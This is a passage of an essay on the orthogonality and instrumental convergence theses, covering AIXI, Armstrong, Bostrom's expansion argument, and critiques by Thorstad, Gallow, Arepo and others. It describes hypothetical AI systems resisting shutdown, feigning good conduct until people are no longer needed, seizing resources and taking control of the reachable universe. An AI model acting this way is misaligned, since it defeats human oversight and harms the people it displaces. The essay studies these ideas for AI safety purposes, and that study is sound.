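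To change the final goal, we have to separate it from the reward. Bill Hibbard did this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by describing an agent as Π(ρ, u, w, A, O), where ρ is the agent's initial beliefs about which program is the true environment, u is its utility function, w is how much it discounts the future, and A and O are its possible actions and observations. AIXI is the special case in which u comes from the reward. If we replace only u, we get an agent with the same beliefs and planning method but a different goal.

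Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit what it has seen. One is 3 bits long and the other is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. The shorter program predicts that the left button produces ten paperclips and the right button ten staples. The longer one predicts the reverse.

| Utility function | Left button | Right button |
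|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Number of staples | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The agent that wants paperclips presses left and the agent that wants staples presses right, although they agree completely about what each button is likely to do.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function, roughly one where events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Some other utility functions have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and it is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. The reward grows with every step the agent waits, from 0.9 at step 10 to 0.99 at step 100, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. This is a small exception, because an agent that collected the reward at step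 1,000 would do almost as well as possible.

A more awkward limitation is that these utility functions depend on the agent's actions and observations, not directly on the world. The Arbital article says that making AIXI care about creating real diamonds would not be easy. An agent whose utility depends on seeing diamonds might be satisfied with a convincing picture.

### What an uncomputable agent can prove

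AIXI is a counterexample to sweeping claims about all minds, such as the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must come to value human life. It works only if the person making the claim accepts something like the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging whether a goal is worthwhile will reject that measure, because an agent that turned down a pointless reward would score lower on it.

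AIXI is also the best agent only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent can expect more reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but another agent may do better in a particular one. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" If you say yes, you keep the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes, and the stranger then shoots them. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

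AIXI would also be impossible to build. No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and Hutter describes AIXI as only "limit-computable". A program could keep revising its guess about AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but there would be no general way to know when it had settled.

AIXI would also have trouble with a world that contained it. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), agents of this type typically work well only if the true environment is among the hypotheses they consider. AIXI considers only computable environments, and a world containing AIXI would not be computable. Its formula also gives it no way to rewrite itself, so we cannot use it to learn whether a machine that could do so would keep an arbitrary goal.

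AIXI shows that a planner with unlimited computing power can serve almost any goal it can express in terms of its observations. A real mind has to take shortcuts, and the shortcuts that suit one goal may not suit another. Armstrong tried to get around this problem by imagining a super-agent, as powerful as AIXI, that has some goal G and designs an AI to pursue G in our world. The super-agent would find the best possible design, but that design will be a poor one if no efficient agent with goal G is physically possible. The thought experiment therefore leaves open whether such an agent is possible, which is the question it was meant to answer.

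Armstrong's better argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must claim there is some goal for which no efficient agent could exist, even if a highly motivated human society spent a million years and vast resources trying to design one. That is very hard to believe about the goal of making paperclips, but less so about some more exotic goals, which the thesis also covers.

### From possible agents to ones that people could build

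Armstrong's second step concerns human-level AI. If a machine has a separate utility function, we can change its goal by replacing that part of the program. But neural networks and human brains have no such part, so he turned to the goals people already have. Human beings have included saints, serial killers, firefighters and people who eat parts of their own bodies. He reasoned that we could build a machine with any goal a person has ever had, perhaps by copying that person's brain in software. Rewards and artificial selection could then push the machine's goals further from the human range.

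He also suggested using threats. A person held at gunpoint might file papers or put sharks into tanks with great care, and the threat would not make them any less intelligent. Armstrong imagined putting the gunman and the victim into one machine. A simple part would monitor progress towards the goal and threaten to erase a human-level part, which would do the work because it wanted above all to survive. But because the human-level part's real goal is survival, just as AIXI's is reward, it would serve the other goal only while the threat worked, and it would have a strong reason to disarm the simple part.

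Armstrong grew more cautious as he revised *General purpose intelligence*. In an earlier draft, he claimed that people who could build human-level AI could build it with any goal. In the final version, he narrowed this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" and accepted that his arguments did not prove the thesis for agents that people could build.

Armstrong's third step extends the result to superintelligence. He was mainly arguing against *convergence*, the idea that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. Designers who wanted a machine to have goal G would do everything they could to stop it from drifting towards another goal, and convergence requires nearly all of them to fail, even if they foresee the problem. This is a good argument as long as the designers know how to give a machine a goal. If they don't, Armstrong replied, their mistakes might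 just as well produce machines with many different goals as machines that share a few.

He also argued from the possibility of an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. We could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, and the AI would ask it about the results of each possible action and choose the one that best served G. Together they would act as a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that we could build an Oracle. Some people may be willing to deny that we could, since a machine might need aims of its own to answer questions that well, and might then shade its answers to suit them.

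Armstrong said in the draft that the paper would succeed if people who expect intelligent machines to be moral had to argue for this instead of assuming it, and by that modest standard it does succeed.

### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's version of the argument uses a bribe instead of a threat. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat and do useful research along the way. According to the weak form of the thesis in the Arbital article, there could therefore be an agent that does the same without payment, because it wants paperclips.

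The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. On this view, making an agent that wants paperclips involves no difficulty beyond working out how to make paperclips. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and neither form of the thesis implies that an agent could achieve them.

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, interpreted the strong form as a claim about the length of programs:

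length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

As an invented example, suppose it takes 1,000,000 bits to specify a level of intelligence, 1,000 to specify paperclips and 50,000 to specify human flourishing. The paperclip machine's program is then 49,000 bits shorter than the benevolent machine's, and the difference is the same if a higher level of intelligence takes 2,000,000 bits. The equation would fail if some goals could reuse parts of the code for intelligence, and Taylor rejects the strong form partly for this reason.

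Even if the equation holds, it does not make all goals equally likely. If shorter programs are more likely to arise, as AIXI assumes about environments, then simple goals are more likely than complex ones at every level of intelligence. That would fit Bostrom's view that a machine that counts grains of sand is easier to build than one with human values.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the strong form in comments on the Arbital article. Yudkowsky required only that a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had expected the gap to shrink towards zero as agents became more sophisticated, and thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high on either reading. The only robust argument he saw for it concerned agents with unlimited computing power and had no bearing on efficiency. He suggested that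 a powerful real system might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from growing for their own sake. Complex goals might have to shape behaviour at many levels of the system, which would take more resources than a simple goal would.

He did not think a small loss of efficiency would be disastrous. In a rough model with two rival projects whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a 5% handicap lowers a project's chance of being the more productive from 50% to about 48%. But he thought most plausible ways the thesis could fail would be bad news, because human values were more likely than the goal of making paperclips to be hard to combine with great intelligence.

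### Possible and likely

In the 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay, the writer who polled readers about the thesis also accused people who worry about AI of often defending the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible, which is hard to deny, and then relying on the claim that one is likely. The name is partly to blame, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong also wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that a superintelligence is about as likely to have one goal as another.

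It is a mistake to conclude that an intelligent AI is likely to have unfriendly goals just because it could have them. One commenter on the essay pointed out that engineers could in principle give a car any goal, which tells us next to nothing about the goals real cars will have. The essay's author listed several ways intelligence and friendly goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want a machine that won't kill everyone, and they may find it not much harder to build than any other. The easiest route to AI might be to copy human brains, including human motives. Or a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without a real sense of social responsibility. The author didn't say how likely any of these was, and Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments about what is possible do not rule them out.

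Another commenter replied that the thesis, combined with instrumental convergence, does imply that AI is dangerous by default, because an AI chosen at random would probably not share our goals and would still seek resources. But nobody will choose an AI at random, and the commenter agreed that this argument doesn't show how hard it is to give a machine good goals. As evidence of that difficulty, they pointed to the many clever people who had worked on the problem for years without finding a general solution.

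Another exchange concerned a passage in which Yudkowsky argues from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in ability that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. One reader objected that these premises don't show that the problem is hard to solve. Someone else pointed out that in the next sentence Yudkowsky turns to "further reasons" why it might be hard.

A commenter on another forum post, *Orthogonality is expensive*, called the claim about possibility "trivially true" and said that in practice people tend to imagine a dumb AI with a silly goal that becomes vastly more intelligent and keeps that goal. Bostrom's thesis alone doesn't support this story, which also assumes that the goal would survive the change.

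In a 2012 footnote, Bostrom explained that the orthogonality thesis implies only that "most any combination of final goal and intelligence level is logically possible". He also thought we could sometimes predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers were competent, it would have the goal they chose, and if it began as a copy of a person's brain, it might inherit that person's motives.

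Armstrong expected particular teams, with their own methods and aims, to build the first AIs, and thought these teams would probably focus on a narrow range of goals. He thought the thesis was mainly a warning to them that they could not rely on intelligence to supply good goals and would have to work carefully to instil them.

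## 2014: from a fixed goal to the fate of the reachable universe

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, we would still need to know how it would pursue that goal. Bostrom argued that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi probably wouldn't stay in a basement calculating, and that its goal could determine what happens to billions of galaxies. He made this argument in the second half of his 2012 paper and at greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

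### Means that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the basic point in 2008. He argued that a robot whose only aim was to play good chess would, unless its designers took special care, resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even without being hostile, because it cannot win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives".

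Bostrom kept Omohundro's idea but thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

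He discussed five such means. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for it by surviving. It also has a reason to keep its final goal unchanged, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this. It can plan better if it improves its own reasoning, use its materials more efficiently with better technology, and do more of almost anything with more matter and energy.

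There are exceptions, because better reasoning takes time and energy and not every creature needs it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers might have little use for more intelligence. But for an agent that could become the first superintelligence, extra intelligence at the right moment might give it control of everything within reach.

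A machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi might treat people well for as long as it needed them. Bostrom warned that it would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them, since people might threaten it and their bodies contain matter it could use. Years of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence about its goal.

### From a lead on Earth to an expanding sphere

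In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead big enough to give one project complete control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether any project gets one depends largely on timing. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If a machine needs ten years to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, several projects will be making that transition at the same time. If it needs a week, the leader will finish before the next project starts. Bostrom's argument about the fate of the universe follows the case in which one agent gains control, though many later writers expect power to remain divided.

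Bostrom argued that even a singleton, an agent without rivals, could have reason to keep accumulating resources. It would have no use for the status that people often seek through wealth, but with mature technology it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including faster computers, spare copies of itself, defences, and more living beings. Expansion would also take very little effort, because the agent would have to build and launch only one successful von Neumann probe, whose descendants would continue the expansion. Even slightly useful resources could therefore be worth collecting.

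This is how a modest goal could lead to unlimited expansion, as with the agent that makes 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them. Bostrom also considered an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use other star systems to build computers that work out how to run the planet better, and to keep strengthening the planet's defences.

The reasoning is sound, but such small gains justify expansion only if the agent sees almost no downside to it. A mild preference for leaving other planets alone, or a small worry that its distant copies might turn against it, would be enough to stop such an agent from expanding. A paperclip maximiser has much more to gain, because each new star system means a great many more paperclips.

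An agent might also care less about the future than about the present. If it discounts future resources at a fixed yearly rate, their present value shrinks exponentially. Its territory can grow only polynomially, because it cannot expand faster than light. We might therefore expect a date after which further expansion stops being worthwhile. Bostrom replied that the agent discounts future costs too. Suppose a probe launched t years from now costs C and brings in resources worth R after a journey of T years. With a discount rate of r, its value today is:

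e^(−rt) × (R × e^(−rT) − C)

The factor outside the brackets shrinks with a later launch date but never changes sign, so if a launch is worthwhile today, an identical launch in 100 million years is too.

The length of the journey still counts inside the brackets, however, though Bostrom mentions it only as "a constant factor". At a discount rate of 1% a year, resources that take four years to reach keep about 96% of their value, so an impatient agent would still travel between neighbouring stars. The nearest large galaxy is more than two million light years away, and at the same rate its resources would be worth practically nothing today. Such an agent might fill the Milky Way and stop. Discounting can therefore limit how far a single journey is worth making, even though it sets no end date for expansion.

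Bostrom expected a patient agent to build a sphere of infrastructure centred on Earth and growing at some fraction of the speed of light. The agent's resources would increase in spurts as its probes reached new galaxies and clusters. Growth would end when the accelerating expansion of space had carried everything else out of reach.

Bostrom acknowledged that this might not hold if there were other powerful agents. A latecomer might find that others had already taken everything. An agent might also suspect that it was in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and adjust its plans to suit what it thought the simulation was for.

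### How much is within reach

Bostrom had estimated what was at stake long before he wrote the book. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. A computer built around a star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The number of human minds that such computers could run at once is therefore:

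10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, then each century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 per second. This estimate assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences like ours. Bostrom also made an estimate without that assumption, using 10 billion biological humans around each star, and still got a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

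Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper's title refers to the loss from delay, but *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers who use the phrase usually mean the much greater loss if expansion fails or goes badly.

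In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the estimate to everything that probes from Earth could reach. He estimated that they could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, enough for around 10^35 biological human lives or 10^58 simulated ones. Both population figures are based on the same stars and differ only in their assumptions about how people would live. The number of stars is much more secure, provided that the probes can get there.

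Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how probes might reach other galaxies. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more, so the work would speed up and finish in about 31 years. The swarm would then power launchers that fired probes directly at their target galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator, which could build whatever was needed at the destination, and a rocket for slowing down.

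| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy, as time running the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fastest option takes less energy than the fusion one because an antimatter rocket could be much lighter. Even if the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the swarm could power the launches in about 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket.

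Nobody has built any of this, and Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. At these speeds, a speck of dust can hit a probe like a grenade. If there were ten times as much coarse dust as they assumed, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group (the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours). The reachable universe in Bostrom's argument would then be a few dozen galaxies, which is still far more than one planet, but the numbers of lives given above would be far too high.

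They also gave reasons for expanding other than wanting more resources. A civilisation that had no use for distant galaxies might still send "police probes" to stop dissidents from escaping to them, or to make sure that nobody else got there first. Because the probes would fly straight to their targets, two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach every star. With so few generations, the founders' aims would have little chance to change.

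Their figures also help show how much intelligence matters once an agent has control. An AI that could build probes for 99% of light speed would reach 36 times as many galaxies as one that never got past 50%, so better engineering would make a great difference at first. But no amount of intelligence would let it exceed the speed of light. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, compared with about 13.3 billion for the 99% probes. Increasing the probes' speed from 99% to the speed of light would therefore not quite double the volume within reach.

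The region that anything from Earth could ever affect contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can see today. Ord writes that in about 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be cut off from every other. These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the model is wrong, more of the universe may be reachable.

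Ord (2020) points out in *The precipice* that the reachable region of the universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year. This loss includes whole galaxies, but it is such a small share of the total that it gives little reason to hurry.

### The cost of waiting a thousand years

We can now compare two AIs. One has a good goal but is slower, and starts its expansion 1,000 years later. The other starts at once but is indifferent to everything we care about. For each of them:

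expected value = chance of securing the resources × share reached × value per unit

The share is a fraction of what an AI starting today could reach. At a loss of one part in five billion per year, a 1,000-year delay reduces the share by one part in five million, to 0.9999998. Value per unit is 1 for matter that serves the good goal and 0 for matter that becomes paperclips. The chances in the table are invented and favour the faster AI.

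| | Chance | Share | Value per unit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower AI, good goal | 0.5 | 0.9999998 | 1 | 0.4999999 |
| Faster AI, indifferent goal | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A 1,000-year delay would lose very little of the future's value, even counting the energy that stars burn unused in the meantime. Bostrom's rule that cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years puts the total loss at roughly one part in a million. By his figures, that is still 10^39 potential lives in our supercluster alone, an enormous number but a tiny fraction of what would remain. If waiting for the slower AI raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 50.001%, the gain would be ten times the loss.

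Expanding aliens would not make much difference to this either. If they were going to confine us to a sphere with a radius of a billion light years, starting 1,000 years late would move its boundary inwards by no more than about 1,000 light years, reducing its volume by at most about three millionths.

The formula also helps explain why Bostrom gave values such importance. Once an agent is in control, intelligence mostly affects the chance and the share, neither of which can exceed 1. The value per unit can be zero, or negative if the goal involves creating vast numbers of suffering minds. If it is negative, increasing the AI's chance or share makes the outcome worse.

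But the result depends on the numbers we put in. If we ignore the tiny cost of the delay, the slower AI is the better choice only when:

value per unit of faster AI < chance of slower AI ÷ chance of faster AI

In the table, the right-hand side is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the faster AI's value of 0 is below that. The ranking changes if the slower AI has only a 1% chance of success and the faster one would produce 2% of the value of a good future. The slower AI then scores 0.01 and the faster AI scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the faster AI ranks higher.

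The slower AI might well have only a 1% chance if the two machines were competing for the same universe, since its rival would have 1,000 years to shut it out. Raising that chance to 50% would then make the future 50 times better in expectation, and greater intelligence might be the way to do it. Good values might also be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values, which might put everything into spreading, a possibility Joe Carlsmith (2025) raises in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*.

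The chance that an indifferent AI would produce something of value is very hard to estimate. A paperclip maximiser might create thinking machines to run its factories, and some of them might enjoy their existence. It might also leave people a small territory to keep a binding promise it made while it still needed them. If value is proportional to resources, a small territory would hold very little of the possible value. Even the whole Milky Way, with about 250 billion stars, has only a few billionths of the 10^20 reachable stars in Bostrom's upper estimate.

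Many people would not count value that way, because they think a second galaxy full of happy people adds less than the first. In an extreme version of this view, a territory's value is the base-10 logarithm of its star count, which is roughly the number of zeros in that count. The whole reachable universe is then worth 20 and the Milky Way alone 11.4. If the faster AI has a 90% chance of taking control and always leaves us the Milky Way, its expected value is 10.3. The slower AI's 50% chance of giving us everything is worth only 10. The faster AI comes out slightly ahead, even though it takes nearly the whole universe for paperclips, because it is more likely to leave us something.

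Bostrom argued that his conclusion survives as long as some significant part of what is good grows in proportion to quantity. He is probably right, because with 10^20 stars, a component that grows in proportion to their number will far exceed one that grows logarithmically, unless we give the proportional component almost no weight. Someone who thinks that value levels off completely can reject the whole comparison, because on that view the fate of distant galaxies matters little once people have enough.

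Preferring benefits sooner rather than later can also reverse the ranking. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit that arrives 1,000 years later is worth about 1/21,000 as much. Few philosophers would discount the welfare of future people just because they live later. It is much more common to think we owe something special to people who already exist, almost all of whom would be dead before the slower AI began its work. Bostrom accepted that anyone who counts only people who exist now, or who will come into existence anyway, must balance safety against speed.

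The example also assumes that the slower AI is only delayed. If it could never build anything faster than the 50% probes, it would reach less than 3% of the galaxies open to an AI with the 99% probes, which is a much more serious handicap than a 1,000-year delay. But a patient agent with no opponents could build better probes before launching any, so the handicap would last only if its intelligence had a fairly low limit.

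### Would almost any goal lead there?

Bostrom infers what an agent would probably do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this inference needs more support than it usually gets. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent may find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. To show that AI would permanently disempower humanity, we would have to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power that far.

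Defenders can answer that Thorstad's scruples are themselves final goals, and that an agent that wants only paperclips has nothing to weigh against robbing the bank. This is correct, but the dispute then becomes about which agents people will build, and Thorstad has a case on that question. The standard examples of machines that took a goal too literally involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that a system can understand what a badly worded goal leaves out, though a chat reply is weak evidence of how a machine would act with real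 power.

His objection weakens the claim that AI will harm us more than it weakens the claim about distant galaxies. Unlike robbing a bank, sending a probe to a lifeless galaxy may have no victims. A machine that cared about people, fairness and the law could still have good reason to expand, because new resources would let it help more people. So an agent with many goals might also fill the reachable universe, and what it built there would reflect all of its goals.

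In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what we should expect from an agent whose basic desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would tend to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its desires, and options that give it more choices later. But he found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

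A small example shows where the bias towards keeping choices open comes from. A machine has to go through one of two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right door lets it choose between two other outcomes. If its preferences among the three outcomes are random, its favourite is behind the right door two times out of three, so the bias is real but not strong.

The obvious reply is that resources make far more than two outcomes possible. If controlling a galaxy allowed a million outcomes and staying at home allowed only one, nearly every random set of preferences would favour the galaxy. Gallow could respond that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes, since there are also a million slightly different ways of staying at home, and a random set of desires might rank any of them first.

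A better reply is that nobody expects to build machines with random desires. People want machines to produce, discover, protect or calculate things, and how much a machine can do depends on the matter and energy it has. The case for acquiring resources is strong for open-ended goals like these, including making paperclips and creating flourishing lives, but for a goal like "keep this garden as it is", the case depends on the tiny extra gains Bostrom described. Premise 4 would be easier to defend if it applied to most open-ended goals instead of almost any goal.

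Another objection is that an agent may not have goals in the required sense. The blog post *Against Instrumental Convergence* accepts that most utility maximisers would seek resources but denies that most possible minds are utility maximisers in the usual sense. We can always invent a utility function to fit a mind's behaviour. A stone on a beach maximises a utility function that gives the highest score to lying there, but this doesn't mean that it will act to stay there.

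Katja Grace (2021) describes pressures that could still make real systems more goal-directed. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes effort, so it has an incentive to make them consistent. Designers who want results also have reason to favour agents that pursue their aims consistently, and any selection process that rewards success tends to favour such agents too. These pressures make goal-directed AI more likely than a count of possible minds would suggest, but they need not make systems fully goal-directed, since a company may be happy with a system that does its job well and has no particular goals beyond it.

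The broadest attack is *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026). Arepo, who also wrote the forum essay on the 2.5 orthogonality theses, argues that instrumental convergence belongs to a family of sweeping predictions that were made before there was any evidence and have rarely come true. Arepo also argues that people have defined it so loosely that it may never have predicted anything definite, and that even on the most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour badly. Arepo thinks forecasts of an AI takeover still rely heavily on the concept and wants to replace it with a framework based more closely on evidence.

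This is partly right. Phrases like "a wide range of goals" have no exact meaning until someone explains how to count goals, and Gallow's results show that the answer can depend on how we count them. But a vague generalisation can have precise, coherent instances. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, it has no opponents, and each probe brings in far more paperclips than it uses up, then sending a probe has higher expected utility than not sending one.

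The thesis is also less mysterious than the word "incoherent" suggests. If no skills or resources were useful for many purposes, general intelligence could not exist, and money would be of little use. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that someone had designed it without knowing what it was for, because many purposes would call for that kind of engineering.

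*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, reports that swarms of AI agents worked together over the summer of 2026 to acquire resources and internet access. Omohundro expected this sort of behaviour. But a system can acquire more computing power just to finish a task, and Bostrom's argument about the galaxies requires a goal that is still unsatisfied when the task is over.

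## 2010 to 2024: whether a superintelligence would discover morality and act on it

In Bostrom's argument, a paperclip maximiser without rivals fills the reachable universe with paperclips because it never comes to want anything else. But a mind intelligent enough to do this might also recognise that paperclips are not worth the effort. If every superintelligence eventually discovered the same moral truths and acted on them, its original goal would make little difference in the long run. Intelligence would then matter more than an AI's initial values, because any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to hold the right ones.

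In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers raised the possibility that a superintelligence would discover morality and act on it. Most of his advice on making AI safe assumed, with Hume, that a machine could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, machines that rapidly made themselves more intelligent would also rapidly become more moral, which Chalmers called a "morality explosion".

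Chalmers saw several gaps in this reasoning. A machine might become more intelligent without becoming more rational. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and skill at engineering and strategy would not provide it. Even if intelligence affects a machine's values, it need not make them more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He thought engineers could build at least limited systems that keep their goals separate from their reasoning, but he doubted that every AI would work this way, or that people do.

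### What would have to be true

Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four possible weak points in the standard account of what a superintelligence would want. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive". In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström set out what the moral objection needs, and called it the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

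1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones are true.
3. Any such agent that knows the moral truth will act on it (a strong form of moral internalism).

If there are no moral truths, a paperclip maximiser about to turn a city into paperclips has none to discover. It can still learn that nearly everyone condemns killing, but this is only a fact about people, like their fondness for sugar. Häggström imagines a machine that cares only about winning at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments without caring that it would.

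If there are moral truths but intelligence isn't enough to find them, a superintelligence may never learn that it shouldn't kill people. It might even pursue a false morality wholeheartedly, which could be worse than making paperclips. And if it can know a moral truth without being moved to act on it, it may kill people even though it understands why that is wrong.

The condition that a superintelligence would act on moral truth is also stronger than most versions of internalism, which hold only that a moral judgement brings some motivation. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh that motivation.

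Häggström remarks that if all of this held, we would live in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would try to make things objectively better. This isn't absurd, since any such arrangement can presumably also work out that 7 is prime, but a mind can know that without wanting anything in particular.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) reports how many metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accept realism and internalism. Its figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, and include people who only lean towards a view.

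| Question | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Is moral internalism true? | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

The survey had no question about whether we can know moral truths, but Dung says scepticism about such knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates.

The objection works only if realism and internalism are both true. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung notes that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. This pattern makes sense because the more a moral truth resembles an ordinary fact that holds whatever anyone wants, the harder it is to see why learning it must change what someone wants.

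A survey can't show who is right. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, recommends giving it some probability between zero and one. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if the Tall Order is false and no chance if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true should then put the overall risk at 8%, which is still far too high to ignore. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 9* includes similar advice to proceed for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

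There are also possibilities between "almost any goal" and "one true goal". Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's final goal as a point that can move as the AI changes its mind, and asks where it could come to rest. On the orthogonality thesis it could stop almost anywhere, while on the Tall Order it could stop only at the goal that true morality prescribes. But there might be a handful of resting places, with the starting point determining which one the AI reaches. Designers could then choose among those final goals by choosing the AI's starting values, but they couldn't add new ones. The starting values would still decide the fate of the universe, though only among the few outcomes those goals allow.

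### Arguments that intelligence would bring morality with it

Several writers have taken up Armstrong's challenge to argue that intelligent machines would be moral.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that the instruction "maximise paperclips" is surprisingly vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous, because it has to leave some paper and some people. Programmers could settle a few of these questions in advance but not all, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

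Petersen names the resulting puzzle after Hume. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones. If the machine revises its goal to meet some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Without a standard, the revision is arbitrary, so the machine has learned nothing.

Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, which means making all the machine's beliefs and goals fit together without treating any of them as fixed. People seem to do something similar. When Dickens's Scrooge gives up hoarding money and comes to value good company, we could say that he has found a better way to get the happiness he always wanted. But "happiness" is so vague that he also had to work out what he wanted.

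Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Petersen therefore adds a claim about what a superintelligence would believe about itself.

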